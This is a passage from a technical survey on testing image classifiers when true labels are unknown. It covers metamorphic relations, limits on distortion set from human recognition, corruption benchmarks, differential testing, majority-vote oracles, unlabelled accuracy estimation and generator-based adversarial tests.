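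Two graduate students independently checked random samples. They confirmed 64.1 percent of 654 violations with the object hidden and 96.4 percent of 1,069 with the background hidden. In one confirmed violation, a network still output "goldfinch" after a rectangle had covered the bird. Most false alarms came from pictures with several objects of the same class. In a picture labelled "confectionery", the rectangle covered only part of the confectionery. In other false alarms the rectangle was too small for the object, and in one, the upper half of a drilling platform remained visible. Several objects of the same class do not cause false alarms when the tester hides the background, because one visible object justifies the label.

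These percentages measure whether the covering worked as intended. The students checked whether the object had disappeared or remained visible, but they could not check why the network gave its answer. Plain rectangles also look unlike anything in the training photographs, and a network may fail on an object surrounded by grey for that reason alone.

The result also depends somewhat on the colour. On another network, the researchers repeated the tests with 15 colours and a majority vote. Of the 232 violations that three colours had found with the object hidden, 63 disappeared. With the background hidden, only 249 of 5,394 disappeared. The team concluded that three colours were enough, which seems fair for the background test but less so for the object test.

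### How strong a change may be

De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, explain why the strength of a transformation matters. A transformation that barely changes a picture makes the test trivial, but if it destroys the picture's content, the tester can't blame the resulting failure on the model. They tried 50 ways of altering images on two models that search for similar pictures, and weather simulation was among those that caused the most failures. But they tested each technique at only one strength, and they warn that milder or stronger settings could change the results.

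Rotating a handwritten 6 shows the difficulty. The angles in this table are rough guesses, since only an experiment with people could settle them:

| Rotation | What a person probably sees | Correct relation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 degrees | A 6, perhaps written at a slant | The label stays 6 |
| 30 to 60 degrees | A tilted 6 that some people hesitate over | Uncertain |
| 60 to 120 degrees | A loop with a tail, lying on its side | None, because the image is invalid |
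| 120 to 150 degrees | A tilted 9 that some people hesitate over | Uncertain |
| 150 to 180 degrees | A 9 | The label changes to 9 |

Suppose a tester assumes that rotation never changes the label and rotates an image of a 6 by 180 degrees. A classifier that correctly outputs 9 will fail the test, and one that still outputs 6 will pass. Around 90 degrees, neither result is meaningful because the image is not clearly a 6 or a 9.

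The limit also depends on the digit. An 8 rotated by 180 degrees is still an 8, but a 4 is no longer a digit. At small angles, the tester can apply one rule to every image without knowing its label. At large angles, the rule differs by digit, so the tester needs the source image's label and loses the main advantage of the method.

Some tools limit strength with a numerical measure of image quality. Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, search for damaging combinations of transformations and require a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 decibels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this ratio is

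10 · log₁₀(1/MSE),

where MSE is now the mean squared change in the pixel values. The 20-decibel limit therefore allows an average squared change of 0.01, which corresponds to changing every value by a tenth of its range.

This is an l2 bound expressed in different units, and it has the same weakness. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit allows an l2 norm of about 39. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with an edit whose l2 norm was only 19. The threshold can screen out excessive distortion, but testers have to choose transformations that keep the content the same.

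### Limits from human recognition

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limits by testing how much distortion people can tolerate. Its principle is that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the classifier's either.

The researchers first needed a common scale of strength for the transformations. They used Visual Information Fidelity, an existing formula that estimates how much of the visual information in the original survives. They didn't rely on a transformation's settings because the same increase in brightness can make objects easier to see in a dark photograph but hide them in a pale one. Their measure of visual change is 1 minus the Visual Information Fidelity score. It is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture becomes unrecognisable.

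About 2,000 online participants viewed images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. For each of eight transformations, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs. Five people judged every image, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then sorted the pairs by amount of visual change and used a statistical test to find the level of change at which human performance dropped significantly.

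They calculated one limit for accuracy, meaning agreement with the true label, and another for consistency, meaning agreement between the answers for the original and altered versions. They repeated the experiment for four transformations on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested |
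| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| RGB colour change | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested |

Within the accuracy limit, the classifier must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, which the tester can check only with labels. Within the consistency limit, it must keep its original output as often as it does for the slightest changes, which the tester can check without labels. None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met these requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some shortfalls were tiny, such as the drop in accuracy from 99.5 to 99.1 percent for the ImageNet network ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise. The accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network fell much more under contrast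 changes, from 99.4 to 91.3 percent.

These limits are better justified than a round number of decibels, but they apply to averages. Human accuracy over a group of pictures can hold steady even if a few of them have become unreadable. The method is therefore better suited to comparing error rates than to proving that a particular output is wrong. The limits are also specific to one task and one image collection, as the lower CIFAR-10 figures show. Someone who can still recognize a car in a very blurred photograph could hardly tell two breeds of dog apart at the same level of blur. People given more than 200 milliseconds would probably tolerate stronger changes.

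Visual Information Fidelity doesn't cover rotation. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the experiments to 7,718 people, 14 transformations and 16 categories. They state that the measure restricts the approach to pixel-level changes such as noise and blur. Geometric changes would need another measure, so these experiments don't establish how far a 6 can be rotated before its label should change.

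### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled images altered in advance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known one, ImageNet-C, which contains the ImageNet validation images with noise, blur, frost and other effects at five preset strengths. Every altered image keeps its original label, so the benchmark relies on a same-label relation, but it compares the classifier's output with the label rather than with the output for the original image. It measures performance under common distortions rather than worst-case changes.

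Both experiments on human recognition found problems with ImageNet-C's five preset strengths. Hu and colleagues found that the brightness presets go beyond the range that people tolerate, while those for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stop short of its limit. Shen and colleagues found that the presets leave large parts of the scale of visual change untested. When they sampled the scale more evenly, they found a wider gap between networks and people than in the benchmark results. No network matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency.

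*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that ImageNet-C worked well when developers trained networks on clean ImageNet photographs. Developers now train newer networks on huge collections of web images, including noisy, blurred and heavily compressed ones. A high score therefore no longer shows that a network can cope with unfamiliar distortions, since its training images may have included the same ones.

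Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. They applied these at five strengths to photographs in 16 broad classes, which gave more than 130,000 test images. In a laboratory, 19 students had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best networks matched or outperformed the best of the students.

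This result is compatible with that of Shen and colleagues, who tested older networks on everyday distortions with much shorter viewing times. However, it complicates the use of human recognition as a limit. At the highest strengths, the researchers deliberately made some pictures so hard that people could only guess what they showed. These pictures would be invalid under Riccio and Tonella's definition, but their labels are still right, because the distortion hides the object without replacing it, and a good network can sometimes recognize it. For distortions of this kind, human limits may exclude tests that are hard but fair. Those limits are still necessary for changes such as rotation, which can turn one class into another.

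### False alarms from faulty transformations

In the test that hid objects, most false alarms arose because the transformation had not done what the relation assumed. Faulty input transformations were also the most common cause of false alarms in the 2025 study of language models. That study manually checked 967 violations, sampled evenly across models, tasks and relations, and found that 62 percent were real faults.

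The rate varied considerably between tasks and was high for some relations. A tester can therefore learn a good deal by checking a small sample of violations for each relation separately. In the image tests that hid the object or the background, one relation was right 64 percent of the time and another 96 percent, a difference that a single average would not have shown.

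## Comparing several models when the answer is unknown

A metamorphic relation compares one classifier's outputs for two images. Differential testing applies Weyuker's pseudo-oracle to trained networks by running two or more classifiers on the same image. If one outputs 4 and another outputs 9, at least one is wrong.

Comparing models doesn't require assuming that a generated image keeps its seed's label. If a generator turns a 9 into a clear 4, two good classifiers will both output 4 and the test will pass. The image must still be valid, because a disagreement about a smudge isn't evidence of an error. A disagreement also doesn't show which classifier is wrong, and the test misses any error that all the classifiers share.

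Recent tools still count every disagreement as a failure. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) made 10,000 test images for each of three collections by moving the latent vector of one image up to halfway towards that of an image from another class. Two networks disagreed on 2,756 of the digits, 4,726 of the clothing pictures and 4,991 of the house numbers. The digit networks had accuracies of 99.04 and 98.67 percent on ordinary test images, so they could disagree on at most 2.29 percent of those, compared with 27.6 percent of the generated digits. Some of that increase is probably due to real errors, but an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have no clear label, and the tool still counts a disagreement about it as a failure.

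### DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, combined differential testing with gradient search. Their tool starts with an unlabelled seed to which several networks all give the same label c. It picks one network j at random and changes the image to increase

(sum of p_k over all networks k other than j) − λ₁p_j + λ₂s.

Here p_k is network k's confidence in the original label, c. The first term keeps the other networks at that label, and the second pushes network j away from it. The last term, s, is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The researchers included it to raise neuron coverage. For images, they set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1.

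In each round, the tool computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixels, adjusts it to fit a chosen image effect, and changes the image accordingly. It stops when the networks disagree. There are three effects:

- Lighting changes every pixel by the same amount, and the average gradient determines whether the image becomes brighter or darker.
- Occlusion changes only the pixels inside one small rectangle, which the tool can place anywhere.
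- Blackout darkens several tiny squares to imitate dirt on the lens.

The researchers tested three networks for each of five tasks, three of which used images. With 2,000 seeds per run and only the lighting effect, the tool found 827 to 1,968 disagreements per digit network, 1,969 to 1,996 per ImageNet network, and 1,720 to 1,930 per driving network. In one case, slightly darkening a photograph changed a driving network's output from a left turn to a right turn, towards a guard rail. The totals are counts of disagreements, not confirmed errors. The lighting rule restricts the kind of change but not its size, so a person may be unable to read the changed image.

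The search can find disagreements between nearly identical networks. In one test, two digit networks differed only in their training data. When their training sets differed by 10,000 images out of 60,000, the tool needed an average of 257 rounds to find a disagreement. With a difference of 100 images it needed 616 rounds, and with a difference of one image it found none in 1,000 rounds.

Differential testing can also expose bad training labels. Pei and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and another on a copy in which 30 percent of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated images that the first network labelled 9 and the second labelled 1, then searched for the most similar training images. This search identified 95.6 percent of the mislabelled digits. The method worked because only the second network had learned from the wrong labels.

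The researchers acknowledge that their tool can't find a mistake that every network makes, but they consider such mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train networks independently. Their own digit networks were less independent, since all three belonged to the LeNet family and were trained on the same 60,000 images.

### Majority vote as an oracle

With three or more classifiers, a tester can treat the majority label as correct. Pei and colleagues suggest this as a way to label generated images without human help, so they can be used for retraining.

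The idea also works for conventional programs. In *Multiple-Implementation Testing of Supervised Learning Software*, Alebiosu, Srisakaokul and colleagues compared 20 programs for the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the most similar known example, and 10 for another simple method called naive Bayes. Majority votes on the output helped them find four faults in the nearest-neighbour programs and five in the naive Bayes programs. Programs that implement the same algorithm with the same settings should give the same output, so a program that deviates probably contains a coding mistake. The majority output can still be the wrong label for the data if the algorithm itself prescribes that label. Testers of neural networks, however, need the majority output to be the true label.

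Whether it does depends on how often the classifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose three classifiers are each right on 90 percent of images and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

Now suppose that all three classifiers make the same mistake on 8 percent of the images. To remain 90 percent accurate overall, each must be right on 0.90/0.92, or 97.8 percent, of the other images. If the remaining errors are independent, the majority is right on 99.86 percent of those other images, which is 0.92 × 0.9986 ≈ 91.9 percent of the total. Adding classifiers that share the same mistakes barely helps, because the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 92 percent. If all errors were independent, the majority vote of five classifiers, each 90 percent accurate, would be right on 99.1 percent of the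 images.

The effect on testing is larger than the drop from 97.2 to 91.9 percent suggests. Suppose one of the three is the classifier under test, and there are only two possible labels, so that a majority always exists:

| | Independent errors | 8% of images mislead all three |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each classifier | 90% | 90% |
| Majority is right | 97.2% | 91.9% |
| Share of the tested classifier's errors that the vote exposes | 81% | 19% |
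| Accuracy of the tested classifier according to the vote | 91% | 98% |

In the second case, the vote misses four out of five errors and makes a 90 percent classifier look almost perfect.

### How often real classifiers share their mistakes

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, the two classifiers in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62 percent.

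These classifiers had an average accuracy of 75.6 percent. If two classifiers with that accuracy are both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images, they are both wrong on about 17 percent, compared with 6 percent if their errors were independent. So when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 69 percent of the time. Comparing them would still expose the error if they output different wrong labels.

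*Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for the matches that two accurate classifiers would have by chance. Its measure of error consistency is

κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match),

which is 0 when errors coincide only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always coincide. Putting the ImageNet averages into this formula gives a κ of about 0.6.

Weaker classifiers are particularly poor at exposing the errors of stronger ones. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) examined the same 66 classifiers and measured the share of images that the less accurate classifier in a pair got right and the more accurate one got wrong. That share was below 9 percent for every pair and below 5 percent for 76 percent of the pairs. If the stronger classifier is wrong on 20 percent of images, a share of 5 percent means that the weaker one is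 right on only a quarter of those images.

These image classifiers are older, but newer evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same basic design tend to give the same wrong answers, and that more accurate models do so more often. In one collection of questions, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Choosing models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

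### Checking a classifier in use

The operator of a classifier in use wants to know how many images it gets wrong, but the images arrive without labels. *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (Guerriero, 2020) describes a small experiment with a three-network vote on 20,000 handwritten digits. The vote put the error rate of the network under test at about 1.5 percent, but the true rate was about 4 percent.

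Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, developed an alternative called ICOS, which checks each output against three kinds of rules:

- People write the first kind from their knowledge of where the images come from. If a camera points at a garden, for example, the label "airplane" must be wrong.
- A decision tree derives the second kind from the training images, such as "if these pixels are dark and those are light, the label must be 1". The researchers kept only rules that held for at least 99 percent of the training images they covered, and discarded rules that covered too few images.
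- The third kind comes from a program that learns which patterns in the network's confidences accompany correct outputs, using a separate set of labelled images.

An output that breaks any rule counts as a failure, and the estimated accuracy is the share of outputs that pass. The researchers tested ICOS on 12 networks, three for each of four image collections. They compared it with a vote among the three networks for each collection and with SelfChecker, an earlier tool that compares a network's final output with the outputs of its internal layers. They repeated each experiment 30 times.

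| Method | Share of errors detected | Share of correct outputs flagged as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Three-network vote | 29 to 50% | 0.2 to 5% |
| ICOS with detailed image groups | 61 to 84% | 0.8 to 46% |
| SelfChecker | 72 to 89% | 0.5 to 45% |

The vote raised few false alarms but missed at least half of the errors for almost every network. Guerriero and colleagues attribute this to the shared training data, which makes the networks more likely to agree. The errors that the vote did report were more likely to be real than those reported by the other methods.

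ICOS used information that the vote did not. The researchers sorted the images into groups by their true classes, such as animals and non-animals, and the first kind of rule rejected any label from outside the image's group. In practice, an operator might have such information if each camera or input form received only certain classes. On MNIST, the two automatic kinds of rule detected only 13 percent of the errors by themselves, so most of the success there came from knowing the group. The automatic rules detected 58 percent on CIFAR-10 and just over 70 percent on the other two collections.

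An estimate of overall accuracy can be good even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong, because missed errors and false alarms partly cancel out. One CIFAR-10 network was right on about 70 percent of images. ICOS detected 61 percent of its errors and flagged 22 percent of its correct outputs. These rates give an estimated accuracy of about 66 percent, close to the true figure, although nearly half of the reported failures were false alarms. The vote's rates for the same network give an estimate of about 86 percent. The cancellation isn't reliable, however. For one ImageNet network, ICOS flagged 46 percent of the correct outputs, and the same calculation gives an estimate about 15 to 20 points too low.

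In another experiment, the researchers deliberately introduced a fault by swapping the training labels of two digits, and left the images for the later check unchanged. ICOS did well when they swapped 2 and 7, because those digits were in different groups. Both ICOS and SelfChecker did badly when they swapped 6 and 8, which were in the same group. Finding such a fault takes knowledge from outside the training data. A vote among networks trained on the same swapped labels would also have difficulty, because they would all have learned to label a 6 as an 8.

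### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Some methods estimate only overall accuracy, without judging each output. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) assume that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. They add logical constraints between labels. For instance, if one classifier labels an item as a city and another labels it as an animal, at least one must be wrong. On four data sets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy.

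The basic calculation is simple for two equally accurate classifiers with two possible labels. If each has error rate e and their errors are independent, they agree on

(1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

of the images. An agreement rate of 82 percent then gives e = 0.1, assuming that the classifiers do better than chance. But if 8 percent of the images mislead both, as in the earlier example, two 90 percent classifiers agree on about 96 percent of images. The formula then puts their accuracy at 98 percent, the same overestimate that the vote produced.

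*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a formula that allows for shared errors. When there are two labels, the tested classifier's accuracy and its rate of agreement with a second classifier are related by

accuracy − agreement = e₂ − 2b,

where e₂ is the second classifier's error rate and b is the share of images that both get wrong. The agreement rate equals the accuracy when exactly half of the second classifier's errors are shared. If more than half are shared, agreement overstates accuracy. The tester can't measure b without labels, so the formula explains the error but can't correct it. For two average classifiers in the ImageNet comparison, about 69 percent of the errors fell on the same images. With 1,000 classes they could still disagree on some of those images, which would reduce the overestimate.

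### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest confidence-based method estimates a classifier's accuracy by averaging its confidence in its top prediction for each image. If the average is 80 percent, the estimated accuracy is 80 percent. This works only if the classifier's confidence matches its actual success rate, and the two often stop matching when the images change.

A refinement uses labelled images from before the change to set a confidence threshold. If the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of these images, the tester sets the threshold so that its confidence is below it on 10 percent of them. The estimated error rate on new, unlabelled images is the share for which the classifier's confidence is below the same threshold.

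*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, a method that also uses CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions. FRAP rescales CLIP's scores to make its confidences comparable with the classifier's, then averages the two sets of confidences, giving more weight to the more confident model. It then measures how closely the classifier's output matches the average. A threshold from labelled images again converts these measurements into an error rate.

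The researchers compared the methods in 18 settings in which the test images differed from the training images. The average gap between estimated and true error rates was:

| Method | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Agreement between classifiers | 14.9 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| Treating CLIP's labels as correct | 10.3 |
| Confidence threshold | 8.5 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |

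A gap of 6.5 points is large if the operator wants to know whether accuracy has fallen from 95 to 90 percent. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's outputs with random ones, the average gap rose only to 8.1 points, slightly less than the gap for the ordinary confidence threshold. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore comes from the classifier's own confidences and the labelled images rather than from CLIP.

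The best method also varies from one collection to another. On digits, average confidence was off by 2.0 points and FRAP by 12.4. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average confidence was off by 14.2 points and FRAP by 3.2. Without labels for the new images, an operator can't check which method is more accurate on them.

The estimates tend to be least reliable for poor classifiers. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025), which combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones, shows that the possible error in its estimates grows as the classifiers become less accurate.

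*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that many of these methods also assume that the correct label for any given image stays the same, even if the mix of images changes. Importance weighting, a common technique, gives more weight to the labelled images that resemble the new ones. If night photographs become twice as common, errors on the labelled night photographs count twice as much. This can work when the weather or the time of day changes, but it fails if a factory adopts a stricter definition of a defect, because some correct labels change even though the photographs may look the same as before.

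## Generating images whose label is known in advance

With a conditional generator, a tester can request a picture of a castle instead of labelling a picture that already exists. The generator g turns a latent vector z and a label y into an image g(z, y). The tester assumes that

O(g(z, y)) = y for every z and every y,

and records a failure whenever f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. Each new random z gives another image with a label attached. The images can differ in pose, colour and background, as two photographs of castles do, and the tester doesn't need a distance limit or a transformation with a known effect.

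The tester has to trust a second neural network, the generator, which learned what castles look like from labelled examples, much as the classifier did. Even rare mistakes by the generator matter, because they can make up a large share of the apparent failures. Suppose that 99 percent of the generated images show the requested class, and that the classifier is wrong on 1 percent of those. An accurate classifier will rarely output the requested label for an image that shows something else, so nearly all of the generator's mistakes count as failures too. About half of the apparent failures are then false alarms.

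### Unrestricted adversarial examples

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can recognise and for which the classifier's label, f(x), differs from the human label, O(x). The usual kind of adversarial example must also lie close to a labelled image. An attacker who can make only small changes might put stickers on a stop sign. Without that limit, the attacker could make a new sign with a different font or size, as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

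The researchers used an adversarial network whose training includes an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to label both real and generated images and so pushes the generator towards the requested class. To find an image of class y that the classifier under test labels y′, they start from a random latent vector z⁰ and adjust z to reduce

−log f_y′(g(z, y)) + λ₁ · mean of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c_y(g(z, y)).

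The first term falls as the tested classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second term is zero as long as every number in z stays within ε of its starting value. Without this term, all the searches for one class might end at the same image. The third term falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the image still shows y.

This last term uses one network to check another, and it helps only if the two make different mistakes. Song and colleagues hypothesized that they mostly do. That is doubtful, given how often ImageNet classifiers share errors. The team also had people label the images. Five online workers judged each one and could answer that it showed no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, their majority vote matched the official label 99.6 percent of the time.

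Two of the digit classifiers came with mathematical guarantees against pixel changes of up to 0.1. For each classifier, the researchers generated 1,000 images per digit that it appeared to misclassify. The vote confirmed the requested label for 86.6 percent of the images for one classifier and 88.8 percent for the other. For the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3 and 57.3 percent, so about half of the apparent failures on that digit were false alarms. These failures don't contradict the guarantees, which cover only small changes to existing digits.

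A pixel search with a much larger bound of 0.31 fooled one of these classifiers about as often, but the changes were easier to see. Workers shown an altered digit next to an ordinary one picked out the altered digit 92.9 percent of the time. They picked out the generated digits 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The researchers also attacked adversarially trained networks. The vote confirmed the requested label for 85.2 percent of the digits, 84.2 percent of the house numbers and 91.1 percent of the faces, which the classifier sorted by gender. They gave the confirmed digits to five other classifiers, which labelled 77.1 to 95.1 percent of them correctly. Most of these digits were therefore not hard to read, and the search had found weaknesses specific to one network.

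### Sampling from a conditional autoencoder

Software testers developed a similar method with autoencoders. An ordinary variational autoencoder generates images without labels, so someone would have to label each one by hand, as *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) explains. A conditional autoencoder receives the label during training and again when it generates an image. Byun (2022), in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, describes this as avoiding the oracle problem. The "manifold" in both titles is the small part of the space of all possible images that contains the realistic ones, and the latent vector gives coordinates on it.

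Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, generate a test as follows:

1. Choose a label y at random.
2. Choose a latent vector, either at random or with a search.
3. Decode the vector and the label into an image.
4. Run the classifier on the image and record an apparent failure if the output is not y.
5. Discard the failure if its latent vector is very close to that of an earlier failure with the same label.

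The search looks for latent vectors whose images make the classifier uncertain. It also favours vectors near the centre of the latent space, where most of the training images lie, because vectors far from the centre tend to give unrealistic images. The researchers collected 1,000 apparent failures with each method, and people then decided whether each image matched its label:

| Images | Choice of latent vector | Images generated | Time to generate | Confirmed failures out of 1,000 |
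|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Random | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
| MNIST digits | Search | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Random | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Search | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |

False alarms were rare among the random digits, but they made up a third of the apparent failures because the classifier's confirmed errors were rare too. Of the 300,256 images, 337 (0.11 percent) were false alarms and 0.22 percent were confirmed errors. The classifier was wrong on 0.85 percent of ordinary held-out digits, so the generated digits were on average easier than real ones.

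The search needed far fewer images than random sampling but produced more false alarms. Images that make a classifier uncertain are often hard for people to label confidently too. Measuring the classifier's uncertainty also takes much longer than reading its output, and random sampling found nearly seven times as many confirmed digit failures per minute. Checking an image took a person about two seconds, since they only had to decide whether it matched its label. For 1,000 digits, that still comes to 28 minutes, longer than either method took to generate them.

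In his later thesis, Byun bases the search on the uncertainty of a separate classifier that works on the autoencoder's internal representation. The tests then don't depend on the network under test, so they can stay useful when developers retrain it. He considers images near the border between two classes, such as a digit that looks like both a 7 and a 9, especially valuable. But if people can't decide between 7 and 9, the image is invalid under Riccio and Tonella's definition, whichever label the tester requested.

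Byun and colleagues also tried CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of airport runways, but left both out of the failure tests because the autoencoder's images were not good enough. In a later comparison, Maryam and colleagues similarly found that autoencoders are sufficient for MNIST but that diffusion models produce more valid failures on ImageNet.

### Changing features inside the generator

The methods described so far change only the generator's input. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) instead trains the generator itself to produce images that a particular classifier gets wrong, which makes generation 400 to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier method. Dunn and colleagues' 2021 work on previously undetectable faults leaves a trained generator unchanged and alters its intermediate results while it makes an image.

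Their generator is BigGAN, a conditional adversarial network that can produce pictures of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It has 18 layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another:

g = g₁₈ ∘ g₁₇ ∘ … ∘ g₁,

where g₁ comes first. The early layers mostly determine which objects appear and how they are arranged, and the late ones determine materials, edges and colours. The method adds a set of numbers pᵢ to the output o of a layer before passing it on:

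gᵢ′(previous output) = gᵢ(previous output) + pᵢ.

The remaining layers then build the picture from the altered numbers. If the change moves a dog across a lawn, these layers can fill in grass where the dog had been. A search over individual pixels has no later layers to fill in the background. In the 2021 experiments, the researchers changed only the first six layers because they wanted people to recognise the results as changes to the scene.

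Let p be all the added numbers joined into one list. The method's similarity constraint is ‖p‖₂ < ε, which has the same form as a pixel bound but limits the change in the generator's features instead of the pixels. The tester therefore assumes both that the seed g(z, y) shows class y and that the picture still shows y after a change of this size.

The search aims for a particular wrong label y′ and requires the classifier to prefer it by a margin c. If x_p is the altered image, the loss is

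L(p) = (highest f_k(x_p) among all labels k other than y′) − f_y′(x_p) + c.

Suppose the seed is a palace, the target is "castle" and the margin is 0.2. If the classifier gives 0.55 to "castle" and 0.40 to "palace", the loss is 0.40 − 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.05, so the search continues even though the output is already wrong. If the scores are 0.62 and 0.33, the loss is −0.09 and the search stops. The margin rules out failures in which the two scores are nearly equal.

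The search starts with every number in p at zero and follows the gradient until the loss falls below zero. On average this took 0.8 minutes per test. Dunn and colleagues found that they didn't need to enforce a limit on p, because p grew slowly and was still small enough when the search succeeded. If a classifier is harder to fool, though, p has longer to grow, and the picture is more likely to stop showing its original class. Adversarially trained networks cause the same difficulty for pixel searches.

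### How often people agreed with the label

The evidence for both assumptions comes from an earlier human study by Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*. This version of the method limited p but gradually relaxed the limit. It started at 1, and after each step the program multiplied it by 1.03 and added 0.1, which gives about 80 after 100 steps. The researchers also scaled the change to each neuron by how much its output normally varies, since a change of 0.5 is small for a neuron whose output varies widely but large for one whose output barely varies.

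Five judges looked at each seed and decided by majority whether it showed the requested class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. If they accepted the seed, they judged the altered image the same way. In their 2021 summary, Dunn and colleagues say that about 80 percent of the altered images kept their seed's label. They add that more computation per test could raise this share, because relaxing the limit more slowly leads to smaller changes.

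They also cite the study as evidence that the generator consistently produces the requested class, but the published counts are less favourable. Across four classifiers and four choices of layers, the judges rejected about 28 percent of the seeds, even though the classifier under test had given those seeds the requested label. The share ranged from 24 to 42 percent in individual experiments. Some rejections may reflect the difficulty of the classes, which include many dog breeds, though the judges had a link to an image search for labels they didn't know. Still, O(g(z, y)) = y clearly did not hold for every seed.

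The 80 percent presumably applies only to seeds that the judges accepted. A tester who skipped the vote on the seeds would therefore have the right label for about 0.72 × 0.80, or 58 percent, of the finished tests. Other researchers have since collected independent human ratings of images made with this method, and a later section covers them.

Some generators don't take a label. Dunn and colleagues used one to make faces, so they couldn't know which of 40 attributes each face should have. They searched for faces to which the classifier assigned ten attributes at once, including contradictory pairs such as "Bald" with "Blond hair" and "Goatee" with "No beard". Two contradictory attributes can't both be correct, so such tests need no label.

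### Faults introduced on purpose

Dunn and colleagues tested whether the method can expose a known fault by introducing faults into trained classifiers. For each fault, they assembled several hundred ImageNet pictures in which an irrelevant feature matched the label, sometimes changing correct labels to wrong ones to create the match. In one set, they labeled every picture of a castle or palace "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They trained a classifier further on each set, then used separate pictures to check that it did well when the feature matched the label and badly when it didn't.

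They then generated 200 tests for each of the eight faulty networks, half in each direction. A test counted as detecting the fault if the irrelevant feature visibly changed in the way expected from the fault, for instance if clouds appeared when a palace became a "castle".

| First class and its feature | Second class and its feature | Detected when changing first to second | Detected when changing second to first |
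|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, on snow | Husky, on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, clear sky | Castle, cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, switched on | Monitor, switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, sloping down | Ballpoint pen, sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, handle on the right | Cup, handle on the left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp, strong colours | Volcano, weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, tongue in | Golden retriever, tongue out | 25% | 34% |
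| Orange, with leaves | Lemon, without leaves | 69% | 11% |

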